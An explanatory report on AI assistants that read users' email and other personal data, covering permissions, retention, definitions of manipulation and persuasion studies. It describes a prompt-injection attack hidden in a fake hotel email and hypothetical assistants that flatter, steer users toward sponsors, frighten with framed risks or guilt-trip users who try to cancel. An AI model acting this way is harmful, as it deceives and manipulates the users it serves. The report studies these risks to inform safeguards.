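# AI assistants with access to personal data: safeguards against manipulation and the governance of deployment

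## What does an AI assistant learn from your email and other personal data?

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. Most current assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to its input. Early assistants relied mostly on that training and what the user typed. The companies that run assistants, known as providers, now invite users to link their email, photos, calendars and files so that the assistant can look up information in them and tailor its answers to the user.

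Personalisation means changing an answer because of what the system has on record about the user. It saves effort, since an assistant that can read a flight confirmation does not have to ask when the plane lands. It also gives a system that the user may consult every day access to facts about their money, health and family. Anyone able to shape the system's answers could use those facts to push the user towards a purchase or a belief. Researchers and regulators have proposed safeguards against such manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

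### Google's Personal Intelligence

Google's product for using personal data in this way is Personal Intelligence. Woodward announced it on 14 January 2026 in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), as a test release in the United States that linked Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to the Gemini app. Later that month Google brought it to paying subscribers in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives the example of a family trip. The system takes the hotel booking from Gmail and suggests an ice cream parlour because the user's photo library is full of ice-cream selfies. A wider American release followed in March, and by 1 November the feature had reached Search users in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to the anoni.net community's *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*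 (2026).

The list of connected apps, the accounts a user has allowed the assistant to read or act in, keeps growing. Stein (2026) announced on 23 November, in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, that Search users could add Google Wallet, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow. The Gemini app can connect to more. Google's current help page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the other Workspace services, Photos, Wallet, YouTube, the user's contacts, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping.

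Other companies' assistants connect to much the same material. ChatGPT gained access to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar in October 2026, on every plan including the free one, as Mangalam (2026) reported in *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins*. Apple (2026) says its new Siri AI draws on personal messages, emails and photos. Meta's agent Muse can send emails, book travel and make payments, according to Revell (2026) in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Users can also link mail and files to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

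### One request, from permission to answer

Joan, a hypothetical user, has three recent messages in her inbox. A hotel in Bergen confirms a room for two adults for three nights from 12 June. Her bank declines her application for a £9,000 loan. Her brother writes that their father's illness has come back and that treatment starts on 10 June. Joan asks her AI assistant to plan her weekend in Bergen.

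Joan has to grant permission before the assistant can read any of this mail. Google leaves the connections off by default, and the user switches them on in the settings. Each permission has a scope, the exact set of data and actions it covers. "Read mail" and "send mail" are different scopes, so an assistant with only the first could find the brother's message but could not answer it. Google's Wallet connection has a narrow scope. AI Mode can read the linked accounts but cannot move, manage or invest the money in them, as Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reports. Other connections let the assistant act, and Gemini can create calendar entries and send messages through a user's apps.

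Permissions can also be broader than the user expects. In the Gemini app, a single option labelled Google Workspace covers ten services, including Gmail and Meet. Someone who connects Gmail to Search for better answers in AI Mode also lets Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News use it. Gemini can also read whatever arrives in a connected app later, so if Joan connected her email in January, it can read a message her brother wrote months afterwards.

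Next, the system searches the user's data rather than reading all of it, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). For Gemini 3, the model behind Personal Intelligence at its launch, the limit was one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude. Google uses a technique it calls context packing, which finds the pieces relevant to the request, condenses them, and puts only those into the model's working text. To find them, the model issues a tool call, a structured request to another program, which searches the connected apps. Part of the search uses dense retrieval, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search can therefore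 find a relevant email that shares no keyword with the question.

To answer Joan's request, the assistant would obviously retrieve the hotel confirmation. A search for her mid-June plans might well bring up her brother's message too. The assistant probably wouldn't retrieve the bank's refusal unless she mentioned a budget.

The excerpts then join other material in the working text. The system prompt usually comes first. This is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, written by the provider or by another business that has built a product on the provider's model. It can set the assistant's tone, forbid certain topics, or tell the model which services to recommend. Joan's question follows, along with the assistant's memory, which is anything it has kept from earlier conversations. Google treats past chats, the user's standing instructions and connected apps as separate inputs.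 It has been introducing a switch that turns off all three for a single chat, but each new chat starts with them on. Markers separate the parts of the working text, and providers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than the rest, but the model still receives the system prompt and a stranger's email alike as text.

From that text the model writes its answer, and in doing so it draws inferences, conclusions about Joan that she never stated.

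### What three emails give away

Google's help page openly describes using the data to create insights about "you, your relationships, and people in your world". Depending on the settings, the system matches the user's face with locations and times in a photo library to work out who the user's friends and relatives are and where the user has been. Google warns that the data may touch on race, religion and health. Venkatachary adds that the model "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. This limits what the assistant volunteers, but it can still access the underlying emails.

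Joan's inbox is tiny by comparison, and a capable model could still get a good deal out of it:

| Message | What it states | What a system could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Two adults, three nights in Bergen from 12 June | She has a partner or a close friend; she spends on travel; her home may stand empty that weekend |
| Declined loan | The bank refused £9,000 | She needs cash; she may have debts or an unsteady income; she might accept a dearer lender |
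| Brother's message | Their father is ill again and treatment starts on 10 June | She is worried; she may have to provide care; she may carry a family risk of the same disease |
| All three together | | She may want to cancel the trip; money is short just as costs rise; in the second week of June she may decide in haste |

The information in the last row matters most for manipulation because no single message contains it. It also concerns the father and the brother, who never gave their consent.

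Some of these guesses would be wrong. Venkatachary lists errors that Google was trying to fix at launch. The model might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, or take heavy metal tickets bought for a brother as a sign of the user's own taste. It tends to assume that the user kept whatever they have a receipt for, so it may recommend the sequel to a book they returned the next day. It can also give too much weight to a correct inference and plan a whole Australian holiday around coffee shops. Joan might have booked the Bergen room as a present for her parents, in which case half the first row of the table would be wrong.

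How much an assistant could tailor its answers to Joan, given perfect use of her data, has a mathematical ceiling. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, write *S* for the user's true state at a given moment (her goals, commitments, worries), *H* for everything the system has received about her so far, including her requests, and *A* for what the system does. The system acts only on *H*, so a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

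I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A better model can get more out of the same inbox, up to the limit on the right. Only more data about the user can raise the limit itself, and each newly connected app may do so. The inequality gives no clue to how near the ceiling any real product comes, and an action can reflect a user's state closely without doing her any good. But it applies to exploitation as much as to help, which is one reason why limits on access figure so largely among the proposed safeguards.

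### What stays behind

Some of the material remains stored after Joan has her itinerary. The Gemini app keeps a record of activity that includes data from connected apps. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete that record, so the user has to do that separately. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* found that when OpenAI launched its agent, ChatGPT with memory switched on could combine data from connected accounts with what the user had shared before and store some of it.

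Google may also use the material to train its models. According to the current Gemini help page, if the user's activity setting is on, Google trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences that the system produced from emails, files and photos while answering. When an email is brief, like the brother's four lines, or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". Google's standard assurance that it does not train "directly" on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library does not rule this out. In its January announcement for AI Mode, Google described the training data more narrowly, as limited information such as prompts and responses.

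People may read some of it as well. In an earlier wording of its help page for Search, from when only paying subscribers in the United States could connect their apps, Google explained that human reviewers, including outside contractors, see a subset of the data that AI Mode processes, again including summaries, excerpts and inferences. Before they do, Google disconnects the material from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it, except in cases of abuse or harm. Reviewers do not normally see the photos themselves. The same page advised users not to connect apps holding anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see, which is hard advice to follow with an inbox, since other people decide what arrives there. The practice of human review was still on the Search page on 1 November, as the anoni.net community found. By then Google had also changed its privacy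 policy so that data from connected apps could inform advertising, as Shah (2026) reported in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*

All of this retention is technically avoidable. Google promises in *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that the version of Gemini built into Gmail, which summarises long emails on request, processes what the task needs and keeps nothing afterwards. The two products share a name and can read the same inbox, so a user could easily assume the promise covers both.

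### Four sources of unwanted influence

A detailed picture of a user can be used to benefit the user or someone else. Talebirad and colleagues give the example of a student who is drifting away from her own goals. A system designed to help her could point out the drift, while one designed to benefit a platform could use it to target advertising. With an assistant like Joan's, unwanted influence could come from four sources, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a ban on advertising would not stop a stranger from sending her a malicious email.

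The provider may earn more when Joan uses its own travel service, upgrades her subscription or talks to the assistant for longer. It writes the system prompt and oversees the training, so it can use either to make the assistant favour those outcomes. For example, if Joan asks how to change the dates of her hotel booking, the assistant might suggest cancelling and rebooking through the provider's service, even though the hotel would change the dates for free. Favouring an option for a reason other than the user's interest is called steering. Joan would have trouble noticing it because the suggestion would look like any other advice.

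A high-interest lender would like to reach people whose banks have just turned them down. It can pay the provider for a place in the assistant's answers without seeing any email, because the provider's system has the bank's refusal on file and can do the matching. When Joan asks how to cover the cost of travelling to her father, the assistant mentions the lender.

**Habits the model learned in training** can mislead a user without anyone intending it. Providers adjust their models partly by rewarding answers that users rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. A model trained this way can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering its user at the expense of accuracy. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate approval of an answer from her later judgement of whether it did her good. Training on immediate approval can raise it without improving the later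 judgement. Personal data gives the assistant more information about what its user wants to hear. If Joan's messages suggest that she badly wants to go to Bergen, the assistant may assure her that her father would want her to go.

An outsider can plant text in Joan's inbox by emailing her. Suppose a fraudster sends her a message disguised as a hotel newsletter. In white letters on a white background, the fraudster has included an instruction for any AI system that reads it to report a problem with the payment and pass on a link. Joan never opens the message, but her assistant finds it while searching for "Bergen" and reads the hidden line along with her genuine booking. If the model mistakes that line for an instruction it should follow, the assistant will present the fraudster's request to Joan as its own. This attack is called prompt injection.

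## When does an assistant's influence become manipulation?

Joan's assistant influences her whenever she acts on one of its answers, usually in ways she wouldn't object to. If it points out that her father's treatment starts two days before her weekend in Bergen, she may postpone the trip, but for a reason she can weigh herself. Philosophers call this rational persuasion and contrast it with coercion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as constraining someone's options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer intends. An assistant that locked Joan out of her own files until she upgraded her subscription would come close to coercion.

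Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it doesn't require a false statement. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, gives the example of an airline ticket advertised at "just $199" when extra fees bring the total to $299. Many writers treat deception as one kind of manipulation, since people can also manipulate each other through guilt, temptation or haste. They disagree about what else belongs in the category.

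### The main definitions

Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator acts "intentionally and covertly" and exploits weaknesses in how another person makes decisions. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by reflecting on what affected her choice. Some weaknesses are common to most people, such as relying too heavily on the first number they hear. Others are specific to one person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money, and an assistant could often find these by reading that person's inbox.

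The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes his 1996 definition, on which manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short" of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so under this definition a person who spreads a fear he thinks is justified is not manipulating anyone. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover pressure, such as nagging, that gets people to act against their better judgement.

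In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. In 2025, he described manipulation as influence that does not respect this capacity. He also separates whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for the patient's good.

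Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer four markers for AI systems rather than a single definition:

- **Incentive:** changing a person's behaviour or state of mind increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
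- **Harm:** she would have been better off without the system's action.

They leave open which of these a definition should require, though they think covertness is probably necessary.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, distinguish process harm from outcome harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define manipulative output as output that sways people by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. On this account, manipulative output always does process harm, meaning harm to the person's autonomy or judgement. Outcome harm depends on the result, and even rational persuasion can cause it, as when a parent is persuaded to serve a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Whether manipulation always does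 process harm is disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser's paper, argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology deprives people of their autonomy.

### Four cases from Joan's inbox

Joan asks her assistant where to eat on the first evening of her trip. It suggests a restaurant two streets from the hotel she booked and mentions the distance. None of the definitions counts this as manipulation, even if the meal turns out to be bad. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalisation and regard fitting an argument to the listener as part of proper persuasion.

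An hour after the bank turns down Joan's application, the assistant shows her an offer from a high-interest lender. It states the interest rate accurately but does not mention that the refusal triggered the offer. Susser's paper gives a similar example, in which banks target financially desperate people with advertisements for high-interest loans. Under that paper's definition, the offer is manipulation as long as the trigger stays hidden. If the assistant added "You are seeing this because your bank declined your application", the objection could instead be exploitation, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as a separate category and define as unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances.

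Under Noggle's definition, it is unclear whether the loan offer is manipulative. Joan does need money and the terms are accurate, so it is hard to say which of her beliefs or feelings the offer makes faulty. A false deadline would make it manipulative. Sunstein discusses American banks that sold costly overdraft cover with the slogan "STAY PROTECTED", and he thinks customers could reasonably complain of manipulation. A plainly priced loan gives Joan more opportunity to think than that slogan gave customers, but the offer is timed for an hour when she is unlikely to think much.

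A true warning can be framed to frighten. Joan asks about her father's illness. The assistant replies that having a parent with the disease triples her own risk and urges her to book a screening test. Suppose the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, as in a similar example of Sunstein's. The assistant omits these figures because Joan's messages suggest that she is anxious and that "triples" will persuade her. Sunstein calls this framing mild manipulation, which might be justified if it saved lives across a large population. El-Sayed and colleagues list exaggerating dangers as a manipulative strategy and note that it may work better on someone prone to anxiety. For Noggle, whether the warning is manipulative depends on whether the people who chose the wording thought the fear was excessive.

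Joan wants travel insurance, and the assistant recommends a company without disclosing that it pays the assistant's provider for preference. The policy is also the cheapest one that covers cancellation when a relative falls ill, so an impartial adviser would have chosen it too. Joan loses nothing, but she wrongly believes that the advice was impartial. Posner, in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, describes manipulation as an indirect form of fraud, in which one party notices the other's mistaken assumption and doesn't correct it. Sunstein would not excuse the assistant just because the policy suits Joan. He observes that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car even if she ends up enjoying it.

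Susser and Sunstein discuss cases similar to the loan and the warning. The other verdicts below come from applying the definitions to cases that their authors did not consider.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle (1996) | Sunstein | Markers from Carroll and colleagues | Harm, as El-Sayed and colleagues divide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | No | No | No | Incentive at most | None in the process |
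| Loan offer | Yes, while the trigger is hidden | Only if it misleads or creates false urgency | Probably | All four, if the loan leaves her worse off | Outcome likely; process depends on the wording |
| Health warning | Yes | Yes, if its designers think the fear excessive | Yes, mildly | All but harm, if the test helps her | Process |
| Hidden sponsor | Probably | Yes | Yes | All but harm | Process |

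Definitions of manipulation differ most on whether it requires harm. If it does, the sponsor's influence would not count as manipulation, and neither would the health warning if the test did Joan good. The EU's AI Act sets a similar condition, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But Joan's good result was luck, and the same payment will favour the same insurer when the next user needs a different policy. Carroll and colleagues also point out that sorting harmful changes in people's beliefs from harmless ones requires contested value judgements. A safeguard that has to work before anyone gets hurt therefore needs a standard for how the assistant influences people, even if a court later looks at the damage.

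### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

A system that tests different wordings and keeps those that produce the most bookings could arrive at the one that frightens Joan without anyone at the provider deciding to frighten her. If manipulation must be intentional by definition, it is unclear who manipulated her.

Susser's definition requires intent, and so does Sunstein's 2015 paper. Sunstein notes that cold weather can change what people do without prompting them to deliberate, but he thinks keeping the word "manipulation" for intentional efforts is more useful and closer to ordinary speech. Dropping intent altogether also risks counting accidents as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries out actions at random and once does something covert and harmful that it does not repeat. Calling that manipulation seems to stretch the word.

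Other philosophers think manipulation requires much less than a plan to mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne considers her behaviour manipulative even though she doesn't consciously intend that effect. Michael Klenk describes manipulators as people who disregard whether their method shows the other person any reasons. His description fits a company that lets software keep whatever wording increases sales.

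One can also keep the requirement of intent but define intent without reference to a mind, as Carroll and colleagues do. They cite work by Kenton and others that looks for systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. For example, engineers could place the assistant in a simulation where frightened users book fewer tests. If it learned to drop the alarming wording there, the wording's purpose was probably to increase bookings. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. Imputing it from foreseeable effects resembles negligence.

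The looser accounts are better suited to safeguards. If manipulation strictly required human intention, a provider could let an optimiser find the technique, avoid looking at how it worked, and truthfully deny having meant it, even though Joan would be just as frightened. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, and Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

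### Does the influence have to be hidden?

Manipulation can be done openly. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein told his interviewer that he would be dispirited if people disliked his book, that he had two children and two dogs, and that he didn't know how he would cope. He then pointed out that he had just been manipulative. An assistant could do much the same when a user tries to cancel her subscription, by reminding her of the nights it "stayed up" with her while her father was ill, and she may give in even if she recognizes the tactic.

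Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and his co-authors reply that people who tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. Once the target notices, they argue, she can take the influence into account like any other, so strictly speaking she has not been manipulated. This reply doesn't fit the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone, because the teenager has no need to hide what he wants.

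Carroll and colleagues defend covertness as a criterion for manipulation in another way. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it and does not accept it. But they also cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. Joan can still cancel, so her case falls between persuasion and coercion.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) takes a more modest position, which seems right. More covertness will on average mean more manipulation, so covertness is a good proxy, but it can't be the whole test because guilt trips can manipulate people openly. Sunstein's 2015 paper concludes that transparency can't justify manipulating someone, but that the person's consent can, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique that might help him stop drinking.

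### What a designer could test

A designer needs a rule that testers can apply to an assistant's answers, and each definition suggests a different one.

If manipulation is hidden influence, an assistant should use a personal fact to sway a choice only if the user can easily find out that it did. Testers could show people an answer and ask what had shaped it. Carroll and colleagues warn that such surveys are unreliable, because people may misunderstand the system and because asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. Testers would get stronger evidence by comparing the reasons in the answer with a log of the data the assistant retrieved. The assistant that reproaches Joan for leaving would pass either test, because its influence isn't hidden.

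Noggle's definition focuses on what the user ends up believing and feeling. Beliefs are easier to test than feelings. Testers could ask people to read the health warning and estimate the risk, and if the typical guess were 1 in 50, the wording would have failed. There is no comparable figure for how afraid a daughter should be.

Sunstein's "sufficiently" is a matter of degree, so it is hard to set a pass mark. He says a frequent sign of manipulation is that people feel justifiably betrayed when they learn the truth. Testers could tell users about the sponsor or the loan's trigger afterwards and record how many objected. Because Sunstein treats the standard as objective, their answers would be evidence about the assistant but would not settle whether it had been manipulative.

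Of the four markers, incentive is the one a designer can examine before any user sees an answer. Carroll and colleagues recommend causal influence diagrams, which map a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions to its reward through that thing. For the loan, one such path would be:

timing of the offer → Joan's sense of urgency → accepted loan → reward

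Removing the reward for accepted loans breaks the path. The model could still behave badly, because it can learn to manipulate by imitating human writing. Drawing the right diagram for a real system is also difficult.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue for rules about process partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Their approach leads to a list of techniques that an assistant must not use, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) later counted how often eight such cues appeared and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes, so a low count does not show that an assistant has little influence.

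A list of techniques would also miss the sponsor's influence, because a paid recommendation can be calm, polite and accurate. The philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that applied ethicists often don't need an agreed definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. A designer could do the same here, where the feature is the payment. Testers could submit the same request with and without the payment and see whether the recommendation changes. It might not change for Joan, because the sponsor's policy is the best one for her anyway, so they would have to repeat the test with users whom the policy doesn't suit.

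## Do personal details make an AI more persuasive?

Researchers can test the effect of personal data with the same kind of comparison that could expose a sponsor's influence. They give a model someone's details in some conversations, withhold them in others, and compare how far people's opinions move. These experiments don't separate fair persuasion from manipulation, so they can show whether the data adds to a model's influence but not whether that influence is improper.

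In the largest experiment, personal details made the AI slightly more persuasive. The most quoted figure, a rise of 81.2%, comes from a much smaller experiment and measures something else.

### What the 81.2% compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short online debates involving 900 people in the United States. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation in a survey. A website then matched them with another participant or with OpenAI's GPT-4, gave them a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and told them which side to argue. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's personal details, and GPT-4 had instructions to use them "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with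 the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with the details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If they start even, at 1 to 1, a rise of 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, and the probability becomes

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

So a 50% chance would become a 64% chance, and a 20% chance would become about 31%. Equivalently, Salvi and colleagues report that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

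The human in that contest had no personal details, so the comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it had. Isolating the information requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over a human opponent, which could easily have been chance. Dividing the odds ratio with the details by the ratio without them gives 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, so the details were associated with a rise of about 49% in the odds.

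Because of a calculation error, the original article reported that this rise was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the details made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) gives a P value of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data are about as compatible with no benefit as with a doubling of the odds. Only about 150 people debated GPT-4 in each of the two groups, which is too few to settle the question. Human debaters who could see the details did slightly worse than those who couldn't, though this difference could also have been chance.

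Later papers have been unclear about the baseline. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* repeats the 81.2% increase without stating what GPT-4 was compared with. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe the baseline correctly in their introduction, but their methods section calls the figure an increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization". They then used it to decide how many people to recruit. A standard formula, *d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, converts 1.812 into an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The odds ratio for personal details alone converts to 0.22, and an experiment needs more than twice as many people to detect an effect that small.

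Their own experiment had 835 participants, who read texts on ten political questions that had produced large opinion shifts in the GPT-4 debates. Arguments that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader's profile moved opinions no further than a neutral text did (*d* = −0.01). This shows that having a reader's profile doesn't guarantee persuasion, but it can't isolate the effect of tailoring because no group read an untailored argument by GPT-4.

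### Personal details beside prompting and training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, enough to detect a small effect. Most of them talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

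The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest added the participant's opening rating, and their written reasons for it, to the model's prompt. For the second, they trained models further on successful conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine more details about the participant, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third used a separate scoring model. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, the scoring model used the same details to predict which would most persuade the participant, and the participant saw only that reply.

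On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of a conversation without personal details at 8.5 points, so the details made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than a point in any of the studies. Other changes to the models often did more:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added by it (points) |
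|---|---|---|
| Personal details, average of all methods | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a scoring model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a scoring model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

The last row complicates the paper's conclusion that training matters more than personalisation. In the commercial models, which most people use, the scoring model increased persuasiveness only slightly more than personal details did. But the developers' own training can matter a great deal. Two versions of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in that training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

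Checkable claims seem to explain much of the persuasion, even when they are wrong. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so knowing about the participant had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. Moral reframing, a kind of tailoring that fits an argument to the listener's values, was less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

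The design may understate how much personal details help, because the conversations averaged seven turns and a model with no profile could learn a participant's reasons from the replies. The 0.43 points are the benefit of having the details beforehand.

### Donations, advertisements and heart rates

Real profiles contain mistakes. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the effect of tailoring appeals to the wrong kind of reader in two experiments with 658 and 642 participants. Each person read six short social media posts asking for donations and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning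 man might see an appeal written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

Mismatched posts did worse in the first experiment, and matched posts did better in the second. In both, the AI's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones. Ten cents is a very small stake, but the result for mismatched posts matters for assistants that rely on inferences, which can be wrong. A user whose assistant suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner may trust its next suggestion less.

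Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people advertisements tailored to personality, written for someone open to new experiences or someone prone to worry. Participants preferred the AI's versions 51.1% of the time and human experts' versions 48.9%, which is effectively a tie. Because both sets were tailored, this shows only that a model can tailor advertisements as well as an expert, at almost no cost, and not that tailoring makes them more persuasive. In a second experiment, 800 people compared advertisements that used appeals meant for anyone, such as authority or scarcity, and preferred the AI's versions 59.1% of the time. That experiment also tested how well the text worked with pictures, so the larger margin may not be due to the absence of personality tailoring.

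Other research on tailored messages is divided. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and others, with 1,788 participants in all, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than generic ones. Caffier and colleagues cite further experiments that found no benefit from personalisation.

The biggest effects come from the smallest experiment, which used data that people can't easily control. In Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the four, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after every turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment. Before then, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't.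 Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

The sample size isn't the only reason to treat these numbers with caution. When the model received the measurements, its prompt also told it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. Without the measurements, the prompt left out that instruction. A preliminary test suggests that the model needed both the data and the instruction to adapt to people's emotions. Judges saw signs of adaptation in 99.6% of cases with both, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the data alone. But Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the instruction alone would make the model more persuasive, or check whether it had read people's emotions correctly. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and perhaps people simply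 found this more assertive style convincing.

### How persuasive is a model that knows nothing about you?

Personal data would matter more to a provider or advertiser if models persuaded poorly without it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02). Only one of the twelve estimates behind that average involved personal details, and it came from the GPT-4 debates, so the average can't show whether personalisation helps. It is also dated, since the search for studies ended in May 2025.

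Newer models have outperformed expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

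The researchers told the models to supply information, and the models' advantage came from how much they could supply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Joan's assistant could still overwhelm her with facts about travel insurance if it lost access to all her connected apps.

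### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant that someone uses daily has many more chances to persuade than a chatbot in a survey. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

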